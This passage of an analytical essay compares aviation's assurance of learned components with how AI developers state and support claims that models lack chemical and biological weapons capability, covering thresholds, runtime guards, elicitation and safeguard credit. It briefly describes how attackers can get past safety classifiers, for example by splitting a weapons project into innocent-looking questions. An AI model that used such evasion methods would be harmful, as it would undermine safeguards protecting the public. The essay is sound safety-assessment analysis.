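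The FAA has doubts about judging a network mainly by how its developers built it. It would like developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished network and then show that the network meets them. These properties include its expected error, how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. This would address part of Graydon and Holloway's complaint that none of DO-178C's objectives measures how correct the software is. It would also make the approval more like a confidence rating, because the evidence would cover the finished network as well as how it was developed.

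### Where the rules stand

Most of aviation's material on components that learn from data is still guidance or draft. EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not published it as of September.

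The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It leaves generative AI, which includes large language models, for a later extension. In June 2026 EASA also released new draft technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations in which a person may not be present.

American and European manufacturers would prefer a single standard that both regulators accept, like DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on one, called ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. The first ballot on a draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

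The draft covers only networks that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for anything stricter than Level C, because the committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B. The committee also left information security out of the first edition. Anyone borrowing from the standard for a claim about weapons would find the lack of security guidance almost as much of a problem as the missing levels, because they have to consider adversaries.

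### Why more testing is not enough

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that no test program could be big enough to justify lifting the ban on learned components at the top two levels. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%.

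One way to get this result is to begin by treating every hourly failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another n without one is then

(n + 1) / (2n + 1),

which for 1,000 hours comes to 1,001/2,001. So even the 115,000 years of testing that Bloomfield and Rushby calculated for an airliner's software would give only even odds of another billion hours without a failure.

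Engineers of conventional systems need far less testing because they already understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assessor who is 95% confident, before any testing, that the system has no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without a failure, the assessor can conclude that it will probably run for another 10n hours without one. New airplanes also enter service gradually. If the first few will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure is enough to begin with. A year of flying without failures then supports the prediction for the next year, when more airplanes will be in service.

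A learned component is too opaque to justify 95% confidence in advance, so the tenfold gain disappears. Bloomfield and Rushby call the necessary understanding "currently infeasible" for machine learning. This seems too strong for the smallest networks. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) calculated limits on what certain networks could output, then worked out every way an encounter between two aircraft could unfold if the pilots followed the networks' advice. Under assumed limits on how the aircraft could move, the networks were safe in every case, which no finite number of simulations could have shown. With looser limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

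The same kind of analysis can uncover faults. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a collision-avoidance network whose advice to a pilot changes from a faster descent to a climb, leading to a near collision. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) reports that a network under study at Boeing correctly turned its aircraft away from one flying in the same direction, but did not always do so when the other aircraft was coming toward it. Cofer thought that such proofs might one day help networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs qualify for Level A, but that networks that interpret images could not yet qualify. The proofs require a mathematical statement of the safety property, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft, and nobody has a comparable formula for "gives no material help with a weapon".

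### Putting a guard around the network

Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying on the learned component as little as possible. Engineers surround it with simpler parts that they can assure by conventional means. These parts check the component's behavior while it runs and take over if it goes wrong. This can justify high confidence in the system as a whole, even though the network itself does not warrant it.

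Collins built an experimental collision-avoidance system in which a neural network plans a path around the other aircraft and a conventional backup planner prepares another. A separate monitor predicts where each plan would take the airplane, and switches to the backup if the network's plan would bring it too close to the other aircraft. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network, which is the case the monitor is meant to handle.

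A guard needs a clear definition of what it guards against and a way to detect it. Detection is already difficult for a self-driving car, where the guard may itself need machine learning to recognize a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and propose surrounding the learned guards with successively simpler ones until the outermost layer is conventional.

Both conditions are hard to meet for a language model. A guard would have to detect dangerous biological help in text that may look like an ordinary laboratory question, and the classifiers that developers use for this are themselves learned. A guard also can't support the biology claim, which is about what the model can do without safeguards. It can support only a claim about the model and its safeguards together, which a developer may make instead if the biology claim fails.

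Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a rough scale of how strong assurance should be, with figures they describe as speculative. Weak assurance supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³ and modest assurance about 10⁻⁶, and they associate these with Levels D and C. Fatal accidents call for strong assurance, at about 10⁻⁹, and a risk to humanity's existence might call for 10⁻¹². Aviation will consider a learned component only at the bottom two levels of this scale, while a claim about mass-casualty weapons belongs in the top half.

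### The altitude adviser and a language model

The Collins network and a frontier language model are both neural networks, but the language model lacks most of what makes the Collins network easy to approve.

| | Cruise-altitude network | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend an altitude | Almost anything a user can describe |
| Inputs | Flight data within a defined operating domain | Any text, and often images and files |
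| Changes after testing | None without a new assessment | New versions, new tools, and further training by anyone who has the weights |
| Source of correct answers | Existing software | Experts or laboratory work, at high cost |
| Failure | A bad answer | A good answer, given to the wrong person |
| Worst consequence | Minor | Many deaths |

Freezing a language model's weights gives only limited assurance about what it can do. The Collins engineer describes the altitude network as "same input, same output every time", and a developer could get close to that with a language model by fixing its weights and removing the randomness from its answers. Most of the model's behavior would still be unknown, because a user could find a better prompt or connect the model to a tool that the testers never tried.

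The operating domain makes a much bigger difference to a rating. Because the altitude network has a defined operating domain, its developers can describe a representative set of tests, which makes a generalization bound informative. A language model's developer could calculate a similar bound from a sample of ordinary users' questions. But that bound would be little help in predicting an attacker's success, because an attacker may try hundreds of unusual questions to find one that works.

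Collins has to show that its network does well on inputs it never saw in training. For the biology claim, this ability to generalize is a danger, because the model might work out a step that appears nowhere in its training data. Removing every dangerous document the developer finds therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. A learning assurance process would help to document the removal, but EASA designed it to show that a component can do its intended job, and it has no objective for ruling out other capabilities.

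Copying aviation's current rules would not give the developer a demanding process to follow. The biology claim belongs at the highest assurance level, and neither EASA nor the joint committee has a process for learned components at that level.

However, a capability-absence claim is easy to justify for some learned components. Anyone could be almost certain, without running a test, that the altitude network can't help a novice make a biological weapon, because it can only output an altitude. That certainty comes from knowing the design, which is the sort of knowledge Bloomfield and Rushby want an assessor to have before testing starts. A language model outputs text, which could include instructions for making a weapon, so its developer needs other evidence.

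## What developers claim about CBRN capability and how sure they say they are

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold in its safety policy. A model crosses this threshold if it can give significant help to people with only basic scientific or technical training who want to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

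Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains the rule behind the decision. The safeguards apply both to models that have crossed the threshold and to those for which crossing it "has not been ruled out". Poor testing therefore leads to stronger safeguards under this rule, rather than the weaker ones that would have resulted if Anthropic had required proof of danger before acting.

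OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says OpenAI "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. High is the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, and a model reaches it if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give such help.

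Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) is a group of safeguards that includes classifiers that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. It sets how strongly Anthropic protects a model once the company has decided what the model might be able to do. Despite the similar name, it differs from an assurance level in aviation, which sets how rigorously a developer must check the software.

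Anthropic also had to decide how strong the protection should be. It concluded that nobody could calculate the risk from solid real-world statistics, so it interpreted its own standard qualitatively, as a requirement to identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in them. It acknowledged that the standard could also be read as demanding "higher levels of assurance", but rejected that reading because the costs would be disproportionate to the benefits. It did not aim for strong assurance against attackers who need only a little guidance, whom it considered a less likely threat, though it admitted uncertainty about this. These choices are defensible, but Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had met it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to persuade a regulator.

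### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the two thresholds the company now uses. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the upper one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind.

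Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, applies both thresholds. In a system card, a developer describes a new model's tests and the decisions based on them. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to everyone, while only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos directly.

Anthropic words its CB-1 verdict in three ways in the same model card. In the summary, it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed findings, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it. After the automated tests, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The differences didn't affect the release, because the safeguards are the same in each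 case. But they affect the rating, because someone who reads only the summary would think Anthropic was surer than it was.

The CB-2 verdict is a capability-absence claim. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold, for four reasons:

- It is weak at coming up with novel ideas.
- Its strategic judgment is poor.
- It is badly calibrated on technical matters, for example presenting guesses as reliable figures.
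- It makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

These reasons come largely from people who worked with the model. No expert who tested it rated its help as equal to a world-leading expert's. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the published evidence, also points out that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations run by people. Relying on people seems reasonable for a claim about expertise, but outsiders can't easily repeat these evaluations.

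One result counts somewhat against the verdict. In an exercise on protecting crops from disease, graders could not reliably distinguish specialists' plans from those of general biologists who had the model's help. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in that scenario, which is close to what CB-2 describes. However, the exercise involved only five teams and a single defensive problem, and the specialists still noticed details the model had missed.

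Anthropic says in the summary that it holds its judgment on the two thresholds "with some uncertainty", but its detailed verdict on CB-2 has no such qualification. Anthropic still gave Fable 5.1 the wider biological safeguards it had chosen for the previous generation, so the public release did not depend entirely on Anthropic being right that the model lacks the capability.

The next version followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 again has strong biology safeguards, and organizations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2. The reasons he quotes include "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

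Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". He reasonably asks how high a score would have been needed to change the verdict. Suppose testers give a model 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concludes that the threshold is still some way off. If it would have concluded the same at 4, 5 or 6, the score contributed little to the verdict. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

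### How the upper threshold changed

Anthropic added an upper CBRN threshold to its policy in March 2025. A model would meet it if it could substantially uplift the ability of moderately resourced state programs to develop weapons. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and announced on May 26 that it had revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the current wording, a model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

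Footnotes in the policy make this more exact:

- The weapons in question could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.
- The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs.
- The "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Fixing the baseline at 2023 closes the loophole in comparing a model with whatever is already public, because the comparison then counts all of the increase since that year.

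The change from uplift to substitution can affect whether a model crosses the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the 2025 wording, that finding might well have put the model over the threshold.

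There is a good argument for the newer test, which is whether a model can replace specialists. A team that already has the right specialists may save months by using a model to read the literature. That counts as uplift, but the team was already dangerous, whereas a model that can replace the specialists makes new teams dangerous. If a shortage of specialists is the main barrier to novel weapons, substitution is the capability to watch for.

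But it is also harder to show that a model can substitute for an expert, which makes it easier to claim that it can't. A model could do most of a specialist's work, or turn a mediocre specialist into a good one, and still be unable to replace a world-leading expert. The claim that a model cannot replace such an expert is therefore weaker than the claim that it gives an expert team no significant help, so a reader who compares Anthropic's verdicts from 2025 and 2026 has to check which claim each one is about.

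The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic revised the threshold in late May and reported its difficult verdict on Mythos 5 in June. This doesn't show that it changed the threshold to get that verdict, and its stated reason is plausible. But one benefit of setting a requirement beforehand is that it prevents this suspicion.

### The August Risk Report

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports, which cover all its models together and account for safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15. Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

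"Low" here rates the risk, not Anthropic's confidence that the models lack the ability. Anthropic had already assumed that its best models could help with known weapons. It can still call the risk low because it expects its safeguards to stop most attempts, and perhaps because few people try. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible". In April, *CB Threat Models* reports, it had called the same kind of risk "very low but not negligible" for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The change in wording suggests that the risk went up, but not by how much.

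A rating like this depends on the safeguards behind it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor conversations. The gap began in the month when Anthropic stopped relying on Claude's inability to give such help and started relying on the classifiers, so it is a defeater for any argument that assumed they were always on. It doesn't mean that any contractor sought dangerous help.

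### OpenAI and Google

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, covers abilities such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has separate evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI also tried a new exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which two leading experts in pandemic science attempted to get dangerous ideas from a version without safeguards.

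*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. OpenAI did not publish the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. This is sensible, but readers have to trust two experts whose evidence they can't see. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone who lacks specialized knowledge, so their finding is weaker evidence of what a skilled team could get from the model.

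The biosecurity organization SecureBio independently assessed GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes compared with earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". This finding is relative only to earlier models, which may already have been dangerous.

SecureBio also found that an early version of the model, with its external classifiers turned off, refused only about 2% of requests in one hazardous test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. The whole assessment took less than three weeks. Refusal rates can change within weeks, which is another reason to exclude them from claims about what a model can do.

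OpenAI has been more direct about computer security. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cyberattacks. The wording probably differs because of what testers can safely demonstrate. They can have a model try to break into a test computer, but they cannot have someone build a biological weapon, so a developer may go on "treating" a model as dangerous without ever finding out whether it is.

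Google DeepMind's lower threshold nominally covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level, which the company sets below the threshold to allow time to prepare. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro, which it has since replaced, had not reached the threshold itself.

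| Developer and model | Threshold | Verdict or main finding | Confidence wording | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help for people with basic training (CBRN-3) | Assumed crossed | "has not been ruled out" | C, B, R, N |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not crossed | "a much less clear judgment" | C, B |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Known weapons (CB-1) | Assumed crossed | "difficult to say with full confidence" | C, B |
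| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not crossed | "some uncertainty" | C, B |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Help for novices (High) | Assumed crossed | "decided to treat" | C, B |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Novel threats (one expert exercise) | Weak at devising them | "shows weakness in our tests" | B |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Help for people with low to medium resources | Not crossed | No probability | C, B, R, N |

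Anthropic's 2025 threshold included radiological and nuclear weapons, but its 2026 thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. Saying that Mythos 5.1 "lacks CBRN capability at the upper threshold" would therefore overstate Anthropic's verdict, which gives no information either way about radiological or nuclear capability.

### What the confidence words commit anyone to

Anthropic defines its thresholds at length, but neither the policy nor the card's findings on chemical and biological weapons include a scale for confidence words. "Some uncertainty" could mean 95% or 70% confidence that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2.

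Without a scale, even Anthropic's own verdicts are hard to compare. In June it had a "much less clear judgment" about Mythos 5. In September it had "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1, which it considered modestly more capable. Readers can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic had become more confident because it had better evidence, had become less confident because the model had improved, or was about as confident as before and chose different words.

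Anthropic uses finer-grained confidence terms for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the August report, it breaks the argument into numbered claims and gives many of them a likelihood. It rates unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims in which it rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The main claim can reasonably be stronger than any of the four supporting it, as long as they don't all depend on the same mistake. A similar breakdown for CB-2 would show which of Anthropic's four reasons matters most and how sure the company is of each.

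Developers do not tie their confidence words to a required level of rigour. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, came closest to doing so. It gave figures for testing, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with more general requirements, such as matching the effort it expects from real attackers. It said that fixed methods go out of date, that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks, and that the science was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be.

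Those are good reasons, but removing the number also removed a way to check the tests. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could identify the second shortfall because the policy specified the size of the buffer.

Anthropic's current policy calls on developers to present a "strong argument" that their models won't significantly raise the chance of an attacker causing a catastrophe. The company now considers lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid", and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It eventually wants third parties to judge whether these arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee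 in charge of the policy, make the final decision on its risk reports, and in some cases they need board approval.

OpenAI has a similar difficulty with at least one of its newer tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out simulated laboratory work. Turner quotes the company as saying "we do not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift in that test. Without a threshold, the results can still inform experts, but no score on the test could count as a failure.

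### Where developers still claim an absence

Anthropic and OpenAI have largely stopped claiming that their most capable models lack CBRN capability at the lower thresholds. Such claims now concern the upper thresholds, such as CB-2. gentic.news argues that because these abilities are hard to measure, assessments are biased toward the verdict "not crossed". If no particular result counts as crossing, a developer can point to some remaining weakness in every new model. The article suggests intermediate warning levels, which would prompt caution before anyone is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's early warning level is one example. Anthropic gets some of the same benefit by applying wider safeguards to models it places below CB-2.

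If Anthropic also applied the 2025 rule at the upper threshold, it would have to ask whether it had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, and the phrase "some uncertainty" suggests that it might not have. Anthropic decided to expand the safeguards, which comes close to treating CB-2 as not ruled out, but it still states that the model does not cross the threshold.

Developers also still make these claims about smaller models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard. It often assesses later models by comparing them with its other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier", and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company may skip costly work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance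 the frontier, because it expects the results not to change its assessment.

Inferring that a smaller model lacks an ability because a larger one does saves effort, but it makes the verdicts depend on one another. If the larger model lacks the ability, a model that is weaker at every relevant task should lack it too. But if testers failed to bring out the larger model's full ability, the verdict on the smaller model rests on the same mistake. It is also not quite enough for the smaller model to be less capable overall, since it can still be better at the relevant task.

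Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, need the strongest claims that a capability is absent, because their developers can't rely on safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology, as an attacker might. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold, partly because it generally performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below that threshold.

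Testing a model after training it as an attacker would gives much better evidence than testing the ordinary version. OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss-120b still has to hold for a long time, because people will still have copies of the model even if someone discovers a better training method next year and OpenAI withdraws the claim.

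## Wording the claim and setting the rigour it needs

Nobody can decide how carefully to check a capability-absence claim until the claim is specific enough to check. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, point out that writers on frontier AI use the word "capability" widely but rarely define it. They quote a Google DeepMind description of a dangerous model, one "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" compared with other means. A developer that wanted to deny this about its own model might write:

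> Model M does not significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats, compared with other means.

Two testers could check this claim without making a mistake and still reach opposite verdicts, because it doesn't specify whom to recruit or whether to turn off the model's refusals. One might recruit office workers and leave the refusals on, while the other recruits biology graduates and turns them off.

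### From a vague claim to a testable one

The developer can close the gaps one at a time. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the claim | Vague version | One way to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "A non-expert" | A biology graduate who has never worked in a research laboratory |
| Task | "Develop known biological threats" | Harmless planning and troubleshooting tasks that specialists chose to stand in for work on a listed group of agents |
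| Comparison | "Other means" | Similar graduates with a library and the best AI models of 2023 |
| Size of effect | "Significantly" | More than 5 percentage points |
| Version and tools | "Model M" | The weights of 1 March, with web search and code execution |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Off, including trained refusals |
| Further training | Not mentioned | Up to $100,000 of it, by a skilled team |
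| Validity period | Not mentioned | Six months, or until the weights or tools change |

Put together, the claim becomes:

> One group of biology graduates has four weeks with the 1 March version of Model M. The model has no safeguards, can use web search and code execution, and has had up to $100,000 of further training. A similar group has four weeks with a library and the best AI models of 2023. Until 31 August, the first group will complete the agreed tasks at most 5 percentage points more often than the second.

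This claim is awkwardly worded, but a trial could show it to be false. The developer also has to defend its choice of every number in the claim. For instance, if the developer plans to publish the weights, $100,000 is probably too low, because anyone could keep training the model for years.

The safeguards have to be off because otherwise the test mostly measures refusals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, likewise argues that an upper bound on a system's risks depends on assessing versions without guardrails.

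The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps specify the actor and the version in a claim. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code about severe risks, commits developers who sign it to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model and to test it with the tools its users will probably have. For model theft, the code describes the attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. Claims about weapons would benefit from an equally exact description of the attacker.

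The code generally counts all the versions that together create a risk as one "model", including the most advanced and those with few or no safeguards. A claim about the 1 March weights is narrower. It would remain true even if the developer were running a more capable version internally, so that version needs a separate claim.

The code's definition of CBRN risk also includes the danger that a model might lower the barriers for people who could not otherwise make a weapon, and the danger that it might increase the harm a capable attacker could do. The graduate claim covers only the first. It also covers only biology, so a developer who wanted to make a claim about all of CBRN would need at least three more claims.

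Even the rewritten claim is about proxy tasks. Someone still has to argue that a graduate who fails them would also fail to make a weapon. Precise wording doesn't support that argument, but it makes the argument easier to find and challenge.

### Why consequence alone is not enough

After settling the claim, the developer can decide how rigorously to check it. Developers sometimes skip this step. Google DeepMind did so in its scheming case, and the outside reviewers had to analyze the stakes themselves.

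If the developer sets the assurance level by the worst consequence alone, as aviation does, nearly every CBRN claim gets the highest level. A claim that a small, old model can't help with a radiological device would require the same work as a claim that the company's best model can't help to start a pandemic. Few specialists can do this work, so the developer would either use the specialists' time on the wrong claims or lower the requirements for all of them.

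*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a more extreme form of the problem. Engineers usually combine the severity of a harm with its probability. If there is even a negligible chance that a model causes an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite, and the result no longer helps anyone compare risks. British safety regulation limits how far a risk must be reduced by requiring it to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible for the risk keeps reducing it until the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle helps people decide how much protection to provide, but not how rigorously to check a claim.

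The developer could start by extending the severity scale for weapons to distinguish between an attack that harms people in one building, an attack that harms a city, and a disease that spreads from person to person. The developer could then rank the claims to some extent, though most would still be near the top of the scale.

### Exposure and controllability

Car manufacturers grade rigour by more than severity. Their standard, ISO 26262, which Feakins and colleagues mention as a precedent for AI, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers score each hazardous event on three scales:

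- Severity, from 1 to 3, is how badly the event could injure people.
- Exposure, from 1 to 4, is how often cars are in the situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- Controllability, from 1 to 3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

The sum of the scores sets the level: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. For example, a fault that makes the steering jerk at motorway speed could kill (3), motorway driving is common (4), and many drivers could not correct the jerk in time (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. If the fault were dangerous only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, exposure would score 1, the total would be 7, and the level would be A.

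Exposure should not count when setting the level of a CBRN claim, even though hardly anybody wants to make such a weapon. If one person in ten million has the intention, a service with 300 million users has about 30 such users. Their number can also grow because of the fault itself. A car's faulty wipers don't make rain more common, but people who want a weapon may well move to a model once they hear that it helps. Rarity can lower a fatal car fault from level D to level A, and the same discount for weapons would cancel most of the effect of severity.

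Controllability is more promising, because the chances of stopping the harm after a model has answered differ from weapon to weapon. Police, suppliers who screen orders, and doctors with a treatment may all be able to prevent mass casualties. Someone with perfect instructions for a nuclear weapon would still need nuclear material, which governments guard closely, whereas a contagious disease could keep spreading after the police had caught the attacker. This is a reason to require less rigour for a claim about novices and nuclear weapons than for one about novices and pandemics. The same reason would not apply to a claim about a state that already has nuclear material.

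The danger is that a developer assumes these controls work, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would handle MCAS. The developer doesn't run the controls and may not hear if they get worse. A cautious scale would let these controls lower the required assurance level by one step at most, and only if somebody has tested them.

### Credit for safeguards

Aircraft manufacturers can develop two parts to lower assurance levels if the parts are independent and both would have to fail to cause a hazard. An AI developer might try the same argument. For a model to help with an attack, the capability test must have missed a real ability and the safeguards must let the dangerous answer through. If the safeguards are good, perhaps the test can be less rigorous.

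Suppose the test and the safeguards each fail in one case out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one case out of 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that defeats both at once. The probability of a double failure is then

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900. Having two protections is still much better than having one, but a fairly small overlap has removed most of the benefit.

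For a language model the overlap could be large, because a capability test and a safeguard can share several causes of failure:

- The same list of routes to a weapon may supply both the test questions and the examples that train the classifiers. A route missing from the list is then missing from both.
- An unusual way of asking, such as splitting a project into innocent-looking questions, might bring out an ability that the testers never saw and also get past the classifiers.
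- The same team, working to the same release date, may judge both.
- The developer may choose the safeguards according to the test result. If the test wrongly shows that the model is harmless, the developer applies weaker safeguards.

The link between the test result and the choice of safeguards is the most serious, because a single error removes both protections. It is also the easiest to fix, because the developer can keep the wider safeguards even when the test finds no danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1.

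Two teams of specialists could also write separate lists of routes. Some safeguards, such as checking who a customer is before giving access, don't depend on recognizing dangerous text, so they deserve more credit than another classifier would. No safeguard deserves any credit if the developer publishes the weights.

Any credit given for safeguards, such as a classifier in front of the model, reduces only the amount of checking the developer has to do. The safeguards do not make the claim that the model lacks the capability more likely to be true.

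### When the cause is an attacker

Aviation has separate standards for deliberate attacks. In a 2024 proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*, the FAA found its existing rules, including the one behind the five classes of failure condition, "inadequate and inappropriate" for the cybersecurity weaknesses of connected aircraft. Since the Boeing 787, it has instead written special conditions for each new large airplane.

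EASA added a general requirement to its certification rules in 2020, but the FAA had still not sent its final rule for White House approval by 1 June 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). That day the FAA (2026) published another set of special conditions, for Boeing 757-200s that Honeywell was modifying to connect to outside networks.

The main aviation security standards are DO-326A, which covers the security process, and DO-356A, which covers the methods. In *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*, Torens explains why they differ from DO-178C, the software standard. Safety engineers try to prevent a random chain of causes from leading to a hazard, but an attacker can force that chain to happen.

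DO-356A has its own security assurance levels, from 0 to 3. The level determines how many security objectives a manufacturer has to satisfy, much as a software level does in DO-178C (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024, *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*). Major conditions get level 2, and hazardous and catastrophic ones get level 3.

Torens reports that, for a catastrophic condition, DO-356A requires two security measures that are independent, diverse and isolated from each other, one at level 3 and the other at level 2. The safety guidelines can allow the requirements on one part to be relaxed when there is a second independent part, whereas the security standard keeps one measure at the top level and requires the second in addition. The security approach seems better for weapons, since an attacker who defeats one measure will look for a way past the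 other.

Attackers also make it hard to use a failure rate. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The attacker can then tell other people what worked, so one failure could lead to more, whereas one valve failing doesn't make other valves more likely to fail.

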